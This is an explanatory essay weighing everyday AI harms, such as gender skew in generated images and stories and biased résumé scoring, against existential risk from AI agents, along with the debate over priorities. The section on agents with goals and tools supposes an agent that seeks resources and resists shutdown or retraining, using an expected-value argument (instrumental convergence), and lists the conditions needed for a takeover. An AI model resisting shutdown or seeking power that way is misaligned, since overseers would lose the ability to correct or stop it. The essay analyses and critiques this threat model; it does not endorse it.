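# Everyday AI harms and existential risk from AI agents: how safety work weighs them

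## What the two kinds of harm are

AI safety is research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defends this broad definition, partly because it covers harms of very different sizes. Everyday harms, which some writers call pedestrian, are those that current systems cause in ordinary use, such as when an image generator shows engineers as men or a chatbot helps a scammer write a convincing letter. Existential harm is human extinction or an irreversible loss of humanity's control over its own future. Catastrophic harm is very large harm short of that. Writers set the threshold for it differently, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe it only as harm on a large scale.

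Most of the worry about existential harm concerns agents, AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code terminal or a payment account. Researchers, funders and regulators have limited time and money, so they disagree about which harms should come first. The disagreement drew wide attention in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Over 30,000 people signed it, but *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) recounts that other researchers objected that it focused on speculative risks and disregarded harms the industry was already causing.

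### Pictures and stories of people at work

An image generator learns from pairs of pictures and captions, mostly collected from the web. Training adjusts the model until the pictures it produces for a caption resemble those that came with similar captions. A prompt such as "a photo of an engineer" doesn't specify the person's gender, so the output follows the gender usually shown in training pictures with similar captions.

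Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, traced this in Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator with a public training set. Women appeared in 25% of the training pictures whose captions mentioned an engineer but in only 10% of the generated ones, so the model seemed to have made the skew worse. When the researchers separated the captions that named a gender from those that didn't, however, women made up 40% of the engineers in the first group and 10% in the second, the same as in the output. People tend to mention gender in a caption when it is unusual for the job. For example, captions named the gender in 68% of the pictures of female mechanics and 30% of those of male mechanics. A prompt that doesn't mention gender therefore resembles the captions in the most stereotyped part of the data.

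Their measure of amplification takes the share of women in the generated pictures (G) and in the training pictures (T), both in percent, and compares how far each lies from an even split:

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

For engineers, amplification is 40 − 25 = 15 points across all captions and 40 − 40 = 0 points across the captions that name no gender. Across 62 occupations, amplification averaged 12.57 points with all captions, 8.66 when the researchers removed captions that named a gender, and 4.35 when they also kept only the captions worded most like the prompts. The model may add the remaining 4.35 points of skew, or they may come from other differences between captions and prompts that the method missed.

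Language models learn by predicting the next word in text, so they pick up similar skews from it. *Gender bias in machine learning* analysed 43,368 texts and found 1.43 references to male technicians and associate professionals for every reference to a female one, although women slightly outnumber men in those jobs.

The usual test for occupational bias is to prompt a model many times for the same occupation without naming a gender, count the women in the output, and compare their share with official workforce figures. In a hypothetical trade where women make up 30% of the workers, a model might show a woman in 5 of 100 images, a gap of 25 points. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because a true share of 5% would vary by only about four points either way in a sample of 100. But the size of the gap depends on the benchmark chosen. Against an even split, the same result is a gap of 45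 points, and a model that matched the workforce exactly would still be 20 points short.

In early studies, Bianchi and colleagues (2023) found that DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion reproduced old stereotypes when prompted with occupations, and Luccioni and colleagues (2023) found that men and white people dominated the images generated for 150 occupations. Gupta and Brown (2026) summarise both studies in *Newer Is Not Fairer* and test whether later versions do better. They generated 8,000 images with four versions of Stable Diffusion, using 20 occupations, five neutral phrasings for each and 20 images per phrasing, and labelled the people with face-analysis software. Men appeared in 76.4% of the images. On average, women's share of the images was below their share of the US workforce by 27.1 percentage points in version 1.5, 27.6 in version 2.1, 31.2 in the popular SDXL and 20.4 in version 3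 Medium. Women are 48% of American scientists but were 1% to 18% of the generated ones, depending on the version.

The finding that Stable Diffusion draws too many men in jobs mostly held by women is less secure than the finding that it draws too few female scientists. In Gupta and Brown's SDXL images, 40% of the nurses were men, far above the real share of about 13%. But in *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), which compared six open-weight generators including SDXL, every nurse was a woman, while most surgeons were men. Different prompts may explain part of the conflict. So may errors by the labelling software, which was trained mainly on real photographs, though one of the two researchers checked 50 of its labels by hand and agreed with 48. The shortage of female scientists is too large for errors at that rate to explain.

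Commercial generators vary a good deal. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) tested 13 systems with the same 75 neutral prompts, 25 each for jobs stereotyped as male, female and neither.

| Jobs in the prompt | Men in the images | Men in the US workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Typed as male | 93.0% | 81.1% |
| Typed as neither | 68.3% | 49.8% |
| Typed as female | 22.5% | 17.0% |

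Contreras concludes that the models exaggerate stereotypes, but the results support this only for the jobs typed as male. For the jobs typed as female, the paper describes men as underrepresented in the images, while its averages show them overrepresented, and the difference was not statistically significant. Contreras scored the images with a tool from Aymara, the author's own company, though a human rater agreed with the tool on 135 of 140 images. Contreras also used four chatbots to gather the workforce figures. The evidence that systems differ from one another is stronger. Runway's Gen-4 showed men in 96% of the images for male-typed jobs and 4% for female-typed ones, while Amazon's Nova Canvas showed them in 64% and 37.5%.

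Language models can err in the opposite direction. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, had ten models write 75 story openings for each of 106 occupations. Women were the main character in at least 80% of the stories for 35 occupations, and men for only 5. But when the researchers ranked the occupations from most female to most male, every model's order matched people's ratings of how "male" a job seems more closely than it matched the actual workforce. The stories contain more women across occupations, but a carpenter is still more likely than a secretary to be a man. The ratings come from a 2003 study, so they may not match what people think now.

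In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) observed the same shift during training. They used four successive checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, to generate 9,600 stories about workers in 15 occupations without specifying a gender. Compared with the model before any instruction training, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after the first further stage, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. The stories overrepresented women relative to the US workforce in all but the most male-dominated jobs. The data for the first stage contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, a difference too small to explain the change, so its cause is unknown. *How far can bias go?* (2024) found that an older model of the same family showed women even less often than its training text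 did. The claim that AI "underrepresents women" is therefore wrong for many current language models, but the association between particular jobs and a particular gender recurs.

### From depiction to decisions

Researchers distinguish two kinds of harm from such pictures and stories. Representational harm comes from how a group is depicted. *Bias Out-of-the-Box* (2021), an analysis of the language model GPT-2, describes such harms as "harmful in their own right". On this view, a girl who never sees a female engineer is harmed even if no employer ever turns her down. Allocative harm occurs when a system unfairly gives or denies people something, such as a job or a loan. The same analysis warns that occupational stereotypes may lead from representational harm to allocative harm.

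Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, looked for that link in hiring. They had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations under male and female names matched for popularity, ethnicity and perceived age. The résumés under female names described applicants who were 1.6 years younger and had 0.92 years less experience. The researchers then had ChatGPT score the résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and each additional year of age raised men's scores by about 0.04 points more than women's. Over thirty years that adds up to a little more than one point, which is a small difference unless an employer shortlists applicants based on very close scores. Young women, however, scored higher than young men.

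The experiment shows a stereotype entering a tool that employers use for hiring decisions. This goes beyond depiction, but it is not a measured allocative harm because no real applicant lost a job.

### An agent with a goal and tools

The concern about agents starts from an argument about planning. Suppose a company gives an agent the goal of raising an online shop's sales, along with a browser, a code terminal and a payment account. The agent compares plans by how much each is likely to raise sales and carries out the best one.

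An agent with $10,000 can carry out every plan that an agent with $100 can, and others as well, so its best plan is at least as good and often better. Computing power, passwords and influence over people also give an agent more options. An agent that searches thoroughly will therefore tend to find plans that begin with getting more of these resources, even though nobody included them in its goal.

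Shutdown works differently. Let V be the value, by the agent's own measure, of completing the task, and q the probability that an operator will switch the agent off before then. The prospect of shutdown costs the agent qV on average. If preventing it costs c, prevention pays whenever

qV > c

With V = 100, q = 10% and c = 2, the agent gains a net 8 by staying on. A shop agent can't sell anything once someone switches it off, so it has a reason to stay on even without a fear of death. The same reasoning applies to a change of goal, because an agent whose owner retrains it to write poems also sells nothing.

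None of these steps relied on any fact about shops, and a goal of curing a disease or proving a theorem would give the same result. This is why the argument is meant to apply to almost any goal. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, set it out in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in *Superintelligence* (2014). It is usually called instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with different final goals converge on the same useful means. It predicts power-seeking, which means gaining resources, access or influence because they help with almost any goal.

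The argument has exceptions. The cost c includes the chance that operators notice the attempt and punish it, so close supervision can make resistance a bad plan even by the agent's own measure. An agent with a modest goal, such as ordering twenty boxes of paper by noon, gains little from extra money and nothing from staying on after noon. The argument also doesn't apply to a system that imitates what a sensible employee would do instead of ranking plans by their outcomes. How closely real agents match the argument's assumptions is an empirical question, and the incidents of 2026 are relevant evidence.

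Even an agent that fits it perfectly threatens, so far, only its owner's bank account. Several further things must hold before it threatens humanity:

- The agent pursues its goal over long periods without human supervision. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that such arguments usually expect this to come with greater capability.
- Its goal conflicts with what people need. The usual reasons for expecting a conflict are two faults in training by reward: designers reward the wrong thing, or the system learns a goal that fits the reward in training and departs from it elsewhere.
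- It can take and keep resources against the resistance of people, companies and states, some of which will have capable AI systems of their own.
- People fail to stop it in time, despite whatever warning its earlier and clumsier attempts gave them.
- The loss is worldwide and permanent.

Someone can accept the reasoning about money and shutdown and still reject any item on this list, because instrumental convergence explains why an agent might seek power without giving any reason to think it will succeed.

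### Harmful instructions

Model output that helps a person cause damage falls between the stereotyped picture and the power-seeking agent. This kind of harm requires a user who wants to do damage and an answer that makes it easier, but the model needs no goal of its own. The output might be a false invoice that costs a pensioner $500, code for an attack on a hospital's computers, or steps for making a weapon that could kill thousands.

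These exchanges look alike, since a user types a question and the model returns text. Evaluators also use the same sort of test to look for the mild and the grave versions. For example, Harding and Kirk-Giannini mention both hate speech and instructions for synthesising dangerous chemicals as things a safety evaluation might probe. They also cite Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2023), who count bioterrorism and cyberterrorism among the catastrophic risks of advanced AI.

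However, the evidence needed is very different for fraud and for weapons. A fraudulent letter causes harm if one reader believes it. Instructions for a weapon cause harm only if they add something the user could not have found elsewhere, the user can obtain and handle the materials, and the weapon works. A high rate of dangerous answers in a test therefore shows only that the model will give such instructions. Harmful instructions range from everyday harms to catastrophic ones, so a budget divided between "everyday" and "extreme" risks would split the work on them between the two categories.

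### How the harms compare

| | Stereotyped output | Harmful instructions | Power-seeking agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | Repeatedly measured; effects on people's lives less so | Strong for fraud, disputed for mass-casualty weapons | Disputed at several steps |
| Size | Small in each case, over very many cases | From one victim to a catastrophe | Up to all of humanity |
| Reversibility | Output easy to correct; beliefs and careers less so | Money sometimes recoverable, deaths never | None, if the harm is existential |
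| Who bears it | Members of the group depicted | Whomever the user targets, or anyone nearby | Everyone, including people not yet born |
| Timing | Now, and probably for decades | Now for fraud, unknown for the worst weapons | Unknown, possibly never |

The more certain harms in this table are the smaller ones, and most of the argument about priorities comes from that. Researchers can point to thousands of biased images, each of which does little damage, but to no instance of the loss that power-seeking AI could cause, which would be greater than any other. Repetition narrows the difference in size somewhat. Guilbeault and colleagues cite a figure of more than 400 million weekly ChatGPT users, so a slight distortion that recurs across its answers can reach hundreds of millions of people. That harm is still not comparable to extinction, and adding the two up requires a judgement about probabilities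 that cannot be derived from the measurements.

Everyday harm can be hard to reverse. A developer can release a better model, but Gupta and Brown point out that people who keep using SDXL get no benefit from the improvements in version 3 Medium. Impressions also outlast the pictures that created them. In another experiment, Guilbeault and colleagues had 459 Americans search for images online, and some of them searched for images of occupations. Those who picked an image of a woman estimated the average age in that occupation to be 5.46 years lower than those who picked an image of a man. The images came from Google searches, not a generator, and participants gave their estimates immediately, so the result shows that pictures shift beliefs but not how long the shift lasts. Still, societies have corrected mistaken beliefs and unfair hiring before, whereas extinction could not be reversed.

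The two kinds of harm also differ in who bears them. An unfair hiring tool harms the people it rejects and may benefit the applicants hired in their place, while extinction would kill everyone. For people who give extra weight to those already worst off, this unequal burden is a reason to attend to everyday harms that doesn't depend on how many people each harm affects.

### Why the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mislead

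In public debate, people often distinguish these harms only by timing, calling them "near-term" and "long-term" risks. Bristow and colleagues criticise both terms. "Near-term" is inaccurate because bias and discrimination will be around for the foreseeable future, and it can suggest that people who care about them are short-sighted. "Long-term" is probably inaccurate too, because a failure to control AI systems could do significant harm within a decade, if it has not already. The term also implies that people who apply it to themselves see further than others.

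The labels also wrongly combine timing and certainty, which are separate properties. Unless something changes, hiring software will almost certainly still discriminate in 2050, although that is decades away. A disaster caused by an agent next year would be near, but it is very uncertain. Someone who thought uncontrollable agents would arrive in two years would not call the risk "long-term", even if most colleagues disagreed about whether such agents would arrive at all.

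Bristow and colleagues trace the dispute partly to that last question. They describe two stereotyped camps, Ethics and Alignment, but stress that many researchers fit neither. People close to the Alignment stereotype generally think continued progress will eventually produce agents that humans can't control. Those close to the Ethics stereotype think the chance of this is negligible for the foreseeable future, if it is possible at all. This difference leads to disagreements over urgency, money and regulation.

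"Established" and "uncertain" therefore describe the two kinds of harm better than dates do. A harm is established if people have observed it in systems now in use, and uncertain if the case for it rests on events nobody has observed yet. The words apply to particular claims, not whole fields. For example, the skew in generated pictures of scientists is established, but the number of careers it has changed is not. The words also don't capture differences in values, which Bristow and colleagues treat as separate from probability. Two people who agreed on the chance of losing control of AI could still disagree about what to fund if one wanted to protect the most people, including future generations, and the other wanted to help those most burdened today.

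## The case for putting existential harm first

People who put existential harm first usually accept that everyday harms are real. They argue that extinction would be so much worse that even a modest chance of it deserves the most effort. *The case for reducing existential risks*, from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, argues that a civilisation's first priority should be to survive, because it can solve its other problems only if it does.

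Extinction would be a larger harm than any everyday one, and it would be irreversible. Engineers made aircraft safe largely by studying crashes and changing designs, but no one could learn this way from a disaster that killed everyone. Bostrom (2013) adds, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, that humanity's long survival offers little reassurance about new risks. People have lived with asteroids and volcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years, which suggests that neither will kill everyone in the next hundred, but they have no such record with advanced AI. If this is right, waiting for evidence as firm as that on biased images could mean acting too late. The argument is weaker if less capable systems fail first, in ways that people survive and learn from.

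Finally, advocates say that too few people work on the problem. David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* discusses *The Precipice* (2020), a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, who treats safety from extinction as a global public good. Every country benefits no matter who pays, so each prefers to leave the work to others. Neglect matters because the first researchers on a problem can choose the most promising projects, and later ones usually achieve less. This argument weakens as the problem attracts more money and staff.

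People who put existential harm first still disagree about policy. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to warn about AI. Fortune (2023) reported that he thought the danger close enough to justify "putting a lot of resources" into it immediately, but called a pause in development "utterly unrealistic". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a global ban on advanced AI, including research into better algorithms. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), as treating doom as almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a larger research budget without a ban would achieve little.

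### Counting future generations

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because the survivors of the 99% war could rebuild a civilisation that might last as long as the Earth stays habitable.

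Bostrom put numbers on this in 2013. If a billion people at a time live on Earth for another billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10¹⁶ future lives. Suppose someone reduces the chance of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸. The expected gain is

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸

or 100 million lives. Bostrom therefore proposes that people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. He calls this rule "maxipok" and offers it as a rule of thumb, since he accepts that other moral ends exist.

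The calculation assumes that a life has the same value no matter when someone lives it or whether that person would have existed anyway. Many people reject this and think that killing someone is terrible but failing to create a happy person wrongs nobody. On their view, almost none of the 10¹⁶ lives count, and the case has to rest on people who already exist.

### Counting only people now alive

About 8.2 billion people are alive. Let p be the chance that AI kills them all and f the fraction by which some programme of work reduces that chance. The expected number of lives saved is

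8.2 billion × p × f

If the chance that AI agents kill everyone is 1%, the expected number of deaths is 82 million. This is an average over two possible outcomes, one where everyone dies this way and one where nobody does. Work that cuts the chance from 1% to 0.9% saves 8.2 million lives in expectation.

| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths | Saved if work cuts the chance by a tenth | Saved if work cuts it by a ten-thousandth |
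|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 82 million | 8.2 million | 8,200 |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,200 | 820 | Fewer than 1 |

Whether these numbers justify putting extinction first depends on what else the money could do. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. At that price, $1 billion would save 200,000 lives. An AI safety programme with the same budget would save as many lives in expectation if it cut a 1% chance of extinction by about one part in 400. If the chance were one in a million, eliminating it would save only 8,200 lives in expectation, far fewer than the bed nets would.

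Even for someone who cares only about saving lives, the case for putting existential harm first depends on more than the size of the harm. Its probability can't be too small, and safety work has to actually reduce that probability. Researchers disagree widely about the probability. The effect of the work is even harder to establish, because nobody can compare worlds with and without a safety programme the way a trial compares villages with and without bed nets.

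Extinction is also hard to compare with stereotyping because people don't agree on how many stereotyped pictures are as bad as one death. A project that prevented a billion such pictures would match one that saved 8.2 million lives only if about 120 pictures were as bad as one death, which few people would accept. To match one that saved 820 lives, the figure would be about 1.2 million pictures per death, and reasonable people could disagree about that. The comparison is easier for everyday harms that kill people, such as a chatbot's dangerous medical advice.

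Counting only people now alive also brings in the benefits of AI, and these can reverse the conclusion about delay. Bostrom's 2026 paper assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence, if it goes well, would cure ageing and raise this to about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, building it immediately raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

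which holds for any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33%. When Bostrom lets safety research reduce the risk over time, most of the best delays are under ten years, although they grow longer when the initial risk is very high and research is slow.

Most people would refuse a gamble with a 97% chance of death and a 3% chance of living 1,400 years, even if it raised their life expectancy. The statistician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the accelerationist position he finds in Bostrom's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* "abhorrent". Bostrom wrote in a LessWrong discussion of the paper that he wouldn't endorse, all things considered, the view that counts only people alive today. The model is still useful because it separates delay from safety work. If people are going to build superintelligence anyway, each percentage point off the risk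 adds 14 years to everyone's life expectancy. Someone who accepts Bostrom's assumptions should therefore oppose a long pause but still want a great deal of safety research.

### How low a probability deserves attention

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) makes a more modest argument, which doesn't require an exact probability. He starts from the risk-management rule that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. For example, emergency doctors accept many false alarms because missing a heart attack is so dangerous, and criminal courts let some guilty people go free because convicting an innocent person is worse.

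The rule has a simple form. If a precaution costs c and prevents a loss L that would otherwise occur with probability p, it is worth taking when

p > c / L

As the possible loss (L) grows, the probability needed to justify a precaution falls. A precaution as harmful as 820 deaths would be worth taking if it removed a risk of more than one in ten million of losing 8.2 billion people. Price gets a similar figure from aviation. With about 100,000 commercial flights a day and three serious accidents a year, roughly one flight in ten million has a serious accident. He suggests this as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk to the species from AI. One flight is hardly comparable to a whole technology, but AI would put far more lives at stake, which seems to favour a stricter limit.

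Price's main example of a failure to follow the rule is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers warned that cold weather could make its seals fail, but managers overruled them. The shuttle exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers had said they aimed for a risk of one in 100,000, while engineers the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed afterwards put it at about one in 100. Price concedes that those who warn about AI are in a weaker position than the *Challenger* engineers, who had designed the part that failed.

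Price applies the rule to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and deal with present risks. He calls it "little short of reckless" for the journal to dismiss leading scientists' warnings and question their motives without the expertise or certainty needed to set aside such a large risk. He argues that people who want to ignore the risk bear a heavier burden of proof because their mistake would do more harm. He doesn't claim that the risk is high, and he acknowledges that there are major figures on both sides. Price is not neutral, since he was formerly academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, but his argument doesn't depend on that role.

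The argument is a convincing reason to investigate existential harm, but it doesn't show that existential harm should come first. A risk can merit attention even when the same money would do more good elsewhere, as in the bed net example. Price himself recommends working on present and future risks together.

### The problem of tiny probabilities

If a large enough harm can outweigh any small probability, people could end up serving whoever describes the largest harm. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after an imagined mugger who has no weapon but promises an astronomical reward for your wallet. You doubt him, but he can always promise more until the reward outweighs your doubt. Bostrom's larger estimates are open to this objection. When he includes future minds running on computers, he calculates that reducing the risk by even a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth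 more than saving a billion lives.

Price replies that the probabilities claimed for AI disaster are "very far from tiny". That answers the objection about the risk itself, but not about how much a particular project reduces it. Even if the chance of extinction were 10%, the chance that one research grant prevents it might be one in a trillion.

The objection has much less force against the case that counts only people now alive. Leaving out future generations limits the stakes to 8.2 billion lives, which keeps the case from leading to absurd conclusions. The grant would save 0.008 lives in expectation, so a few bed nets would do more good.

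### Thorstad's doubts about the value of reducing risk

Thorstad challenges the case built on future generations without disputing its ethics. In *High risk, low reward*, he supposes that every century of human life has value v and carries the same risk r of extinction. A project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later centuries as they were. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Survival secures 1/r centuries on average, counting this one, so the project is worth

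fr × v/r = fv

If the risk is the same in every century, the value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth adds two percentage points to the chance of gaining five more centuries. Cutting a 2% risk by a tenth adds 0.2 points to the chance of gaining fifty more centuries. Both cuts are worth a tenth of a century, and removing this century's risk altogether is worth only one century. That is still a great deal, but it is far less than 10¹⁶ lives. People who think the risk is high in every century can't also expect humanity to last another ten million centuries.

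*Three mistakes* applies similar reasoning to published estimates. An earlier analysis estimated, in its most favourable model, that a $250 billion programme to prevent biological catastrophes would cost $0.125 to $5 per year of life saved. When Thorstad added a 20% risk per century from all causes and counted only the reduction in risk this century, the cost rose to between $250 and $1,000, compared with roughly $100 for the best global health work. He also cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that falling birth rates will leave only 20 to 30 billion people still to be born. In that case, the future would contain fewer than four people for each person now alive, and counting future generations would make much less difference than Bostrom supposes.

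Defenders can reply that the risk won't stay constant. If humanity is passing through a short "time of perils" and will be much safer afterwards, surviving this century secures a very long future. In Thorstad's own model, if the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% thereafter, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. But if the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, the same cut is worth only 0.4 centuries. Thorstad sees little reason to expect a short dangerous period, since new technology created the present danger and later technology will probably be more powerful.

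However, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI ends the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under a single entity that can manage the remaining risks. For AI, this is the most important possibility. Bostrom suggests in his 2026 paper that a superintelligence with the right goals could counter new bioweapons and help states avoid war. Thorstad's argument therefore weakens the general case for reducing existential risk more than the case about AI, though defenders of the AI case still have to explain why the safety would last. His argument also does not affect the estimate of 82 million expected deaths, because those are deaths of people alive today.

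### Not knowing what reduces the risk

Even a likely and enormous harm gives no reason to fund work that doesn't reduce it, and some work might increase it, which would make f negative in the calculation above. Bostrom's 2026 paper lists ways a pause in AI development could backfire. The pause might move projects into secret or military programmes, or come too early and discredit later warnings. Computing hardware might also keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances more suddenly when it ends.

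Advocates answer that a threat people can already identify is easier to act on than the distant future in general. They also treat ignorance as a reason for research. Bostrom suggested in 2013 that the most cost-effective step might be to fund analysis of the risks and possible responses. Price adds that decision-makers often have to rely on rough judgements, because doing nothing also has consequences.

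These replies justify studying the problem more than a large programme to solve it. Thorstad points out that earlier calculations missed several factors that changed the results enormously, so there are probably other unnoticed factors. Work on everyday harm has the advantage that its results can be checked. For example, a developer who tries to reduce the skew in generated pictures can count the pictures again to see whether it worked.

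### Fairness to people harmed now

Adding up expected deaths ignores who bears a harm and whether anyone owes them something. Some philosophers hold that duties to repair past injustice come before duties to improve the far future. Others object to adding up small benefits to many people to outweigh a large harm to one. Cutting a 1% chance of extinction by a tenth improves each person's chance of survival by 0.1 percentage points. Someone jailed because of a faulty face-recognition match suffers a serious and certain harm, and could argue that their complaint is stronger than that of any individual facing the extinction risk.

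This reply also depends on the probability. A 0.1% chance of death is not trivial, since it is somewhat higher than the chance a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country faces in a year. If the chance of extinction is one in a million, the same work lowers each person's chance of death by one in ten million, and the jailed person's complaint is much stronger. Extinction would also kill the people whom present systems treat unfairly, so protecting them is a reason to care about both everyday harms and extinction.

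Hinton brought this dispute into public view in May 2023, when a CNN interviewer asked him about Timnit Gebru. Gebru had co-led Google's Ethical AI team and lost her job in 2020 after co-writing a paper on the dangers of large language models. Hinton answered that her concerns and those of her colleagues were "rather different" from his and not "as existentially serious" as the idea of AI becoming more intelligent than people and taking over (West Hawaii Today, 2023).

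Margaret Mitchell, another former leader of Google's AI ethics work, had already criticised Hinton for staying silent during his years at the company. *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* (O'Brien, 2023) reported that she called it "a privilege" that he could skip over discrimination, hate speech and non-consensual pornography to worry about something further off. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, replied to the CNN remark in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*, saying Hinton really meant that present harms weren't existential to him, a man with millions of dollars. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also criticised the remark in The Boston Globe, although they were fellows at the Center for AI Safety, which had just coordinated a public statement on the risk of extinction. They agreed that future systems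 could be dangerous but objected to presenting that danger as though it trumped the harms of current ones.

Whittaker uses "existential" for threats to a particular person's life or livelihood, whereas Hinton meant threats to humanity. Hinton's comparison is correct in his sense, because biased language models don't threaten to kill everyone. But according to Harding and Kirk-Giannini, the interviewer had asked why he didn't speak up when Gebru lost her job, and the size of the risk from superintelligence doesn't answer that question. He didn't need to rank the two harms, because supporting a colleague would have taken almost nothing away from work on preventing extinction.

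## The case for putting present harms first

People who put present harms first argue that researchers and regulators should give harms already happening priority over one that may never happen, however severe it would be. The best-known members of this group are Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute after leaving Google; Whittaker; the linguist Emily Bender; and the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Deborah Raji, who test commercial systems for bias. Several people in the group think extinction by AI is too implausible to deserve attention.

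Some of the harms they and their allies point to are much graver than stereotyping. In *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, Grossman (2026) mentions chatbots that encouraged people to kill themselves, and blames overreliance on AI targeting for an American strike on a school in Iran that killed more than 100 children. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* describes an AI tool called Lavender. According to a 2024 investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, Lavender produced lists of people for the Israeli army to kill in Gaza. Another system tracked those people so that the army could bomb them at home with their families. Humans directed Lavender, so the deaths did not require an AI that sought power or had faulty goals.

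### Harms with known causes

Researchers can often trace a present harm to a decision someone made. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Gebru and two colleagues, does this for bias in language models. Developers train on web text because it is plentiful and costs little, but the people who write on the web are not a fair sample of humanity. For example, GPT-2's training text came from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a survey had found that 67% of American Reddit users were men. Developers could have used less text and checked it more carefully. TIME summarises the paper as blaming bias on an intentional choice to put speed ahead of safety.

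When the cause of a harm is known, developers can see what to change and everyone else can see whom to hold responsible. Nobody can yet identify the cause of a takeover by AI agents, because one hasn't happened and it depends on several disputed conditions. Buolamwini argues in her book *Unmasking AI* (2023) that existing systems are more dangerous than hypothetical ones because they are real. The fact that present harms are real is a good reason to be more confident about them, but it doesn't make them larger.

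The causes are also less clear than the argument implies. Seshadri and colleagues could explain about two-thirds of the extra gender skew in Stable Diffusion's pictures with the wording of captions, but the cause of the rest remains uncertain. Gadhia and colleagues couldn't explain why further training made a language model write about women so much more often.

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) takes a milder position. It accepts that highly capable AI could pose extreme risks but argues that more urgent harms should come first, especially while research resources are limited. Its case rests partly on evidence from July 2025 that AI progress had recently slowed, which would need to be rechecked before anyone relies on it now.

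### Why a stereotype matters

One picture of a male engineer does almost no harm. The concern is that an image generator repeats the same skew every time anyone asks for an engineer. An illustrator who only draws male engineers reaches a few readers, and other illustrators draw differently. At the rates Seshadri and colleagues measured, a million generated pictures of engineers would contain 150,000 fewer women than a million pictures of engineers taken from the training data.

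Repetition matters even more once a system helps to make decisions. Suppose ten employers each have a 50% chance of wrongly rejecting a qualified applicant. If they judge her independently, the chance that all ten reject her is

0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001

or about one in a thousand. If all ten use the same software and it gives her the same score every time, the chance is one in two. The software is no worse than the average employer, but she can no longer escape its mistake by applying elsewhere.

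The argument also holds only if pictures change what people believe about who does which work. The image-search experiment by Guilbeault and colleagues provides some evidence that they do, since people who picked a picture of a woman guessed a lower average age for the occupation. The searches also affected whom participants said they would prefer to hire, which brings the effect closer to allocative harm. But participants chose the images themselves, so their earlier beliefs may explain part of the gap in their guesses.

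That experiment was about age, but an earlier one by Guilbeault and other colleagues, in *Online images amplify gender bias* (2024), tested beliefs about gender. Some participants looked up occupations in Google Images and others read about them in Google News. Afterwards, those who had looked at images associated particular jobs more strongly with a particular gender.

If employers act on such beliefs, their hiring affects who appears in future workplace photographs, which developers then use to train new models. Researchers have evidence for separate parts of this loop, including the small age effects in ChatGPT's scoring of résumés. They haven't studied the whole loop, so nobody knows how much of today's inequality at work comes from AI.

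### Who bears the harm

Whittaker objects to talk of extinction mainly on grounds of justice. Belshaw, in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, quotes her saying that AI systems already threaten low-wage workers, Black people, women, disabled people and people in countries close to climate catastrophe. She argues that waiting for a threat that also reaches "the most privileged person in the entire world" implies that harm to everyone else doesn't matter until then.

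Gebru illustrates the same concern with a 2015 conversation in which she asked Elon Musk why he worried so much about AI and suggested that climate change was the real existential risk. As she recalled to Duran (2026), in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, Musk answered that climate change wouldn't kill every single human but AI could. By that standard, a disaster that killed a billion people, most of them poor, would not count as existential, because the richest could survive it.

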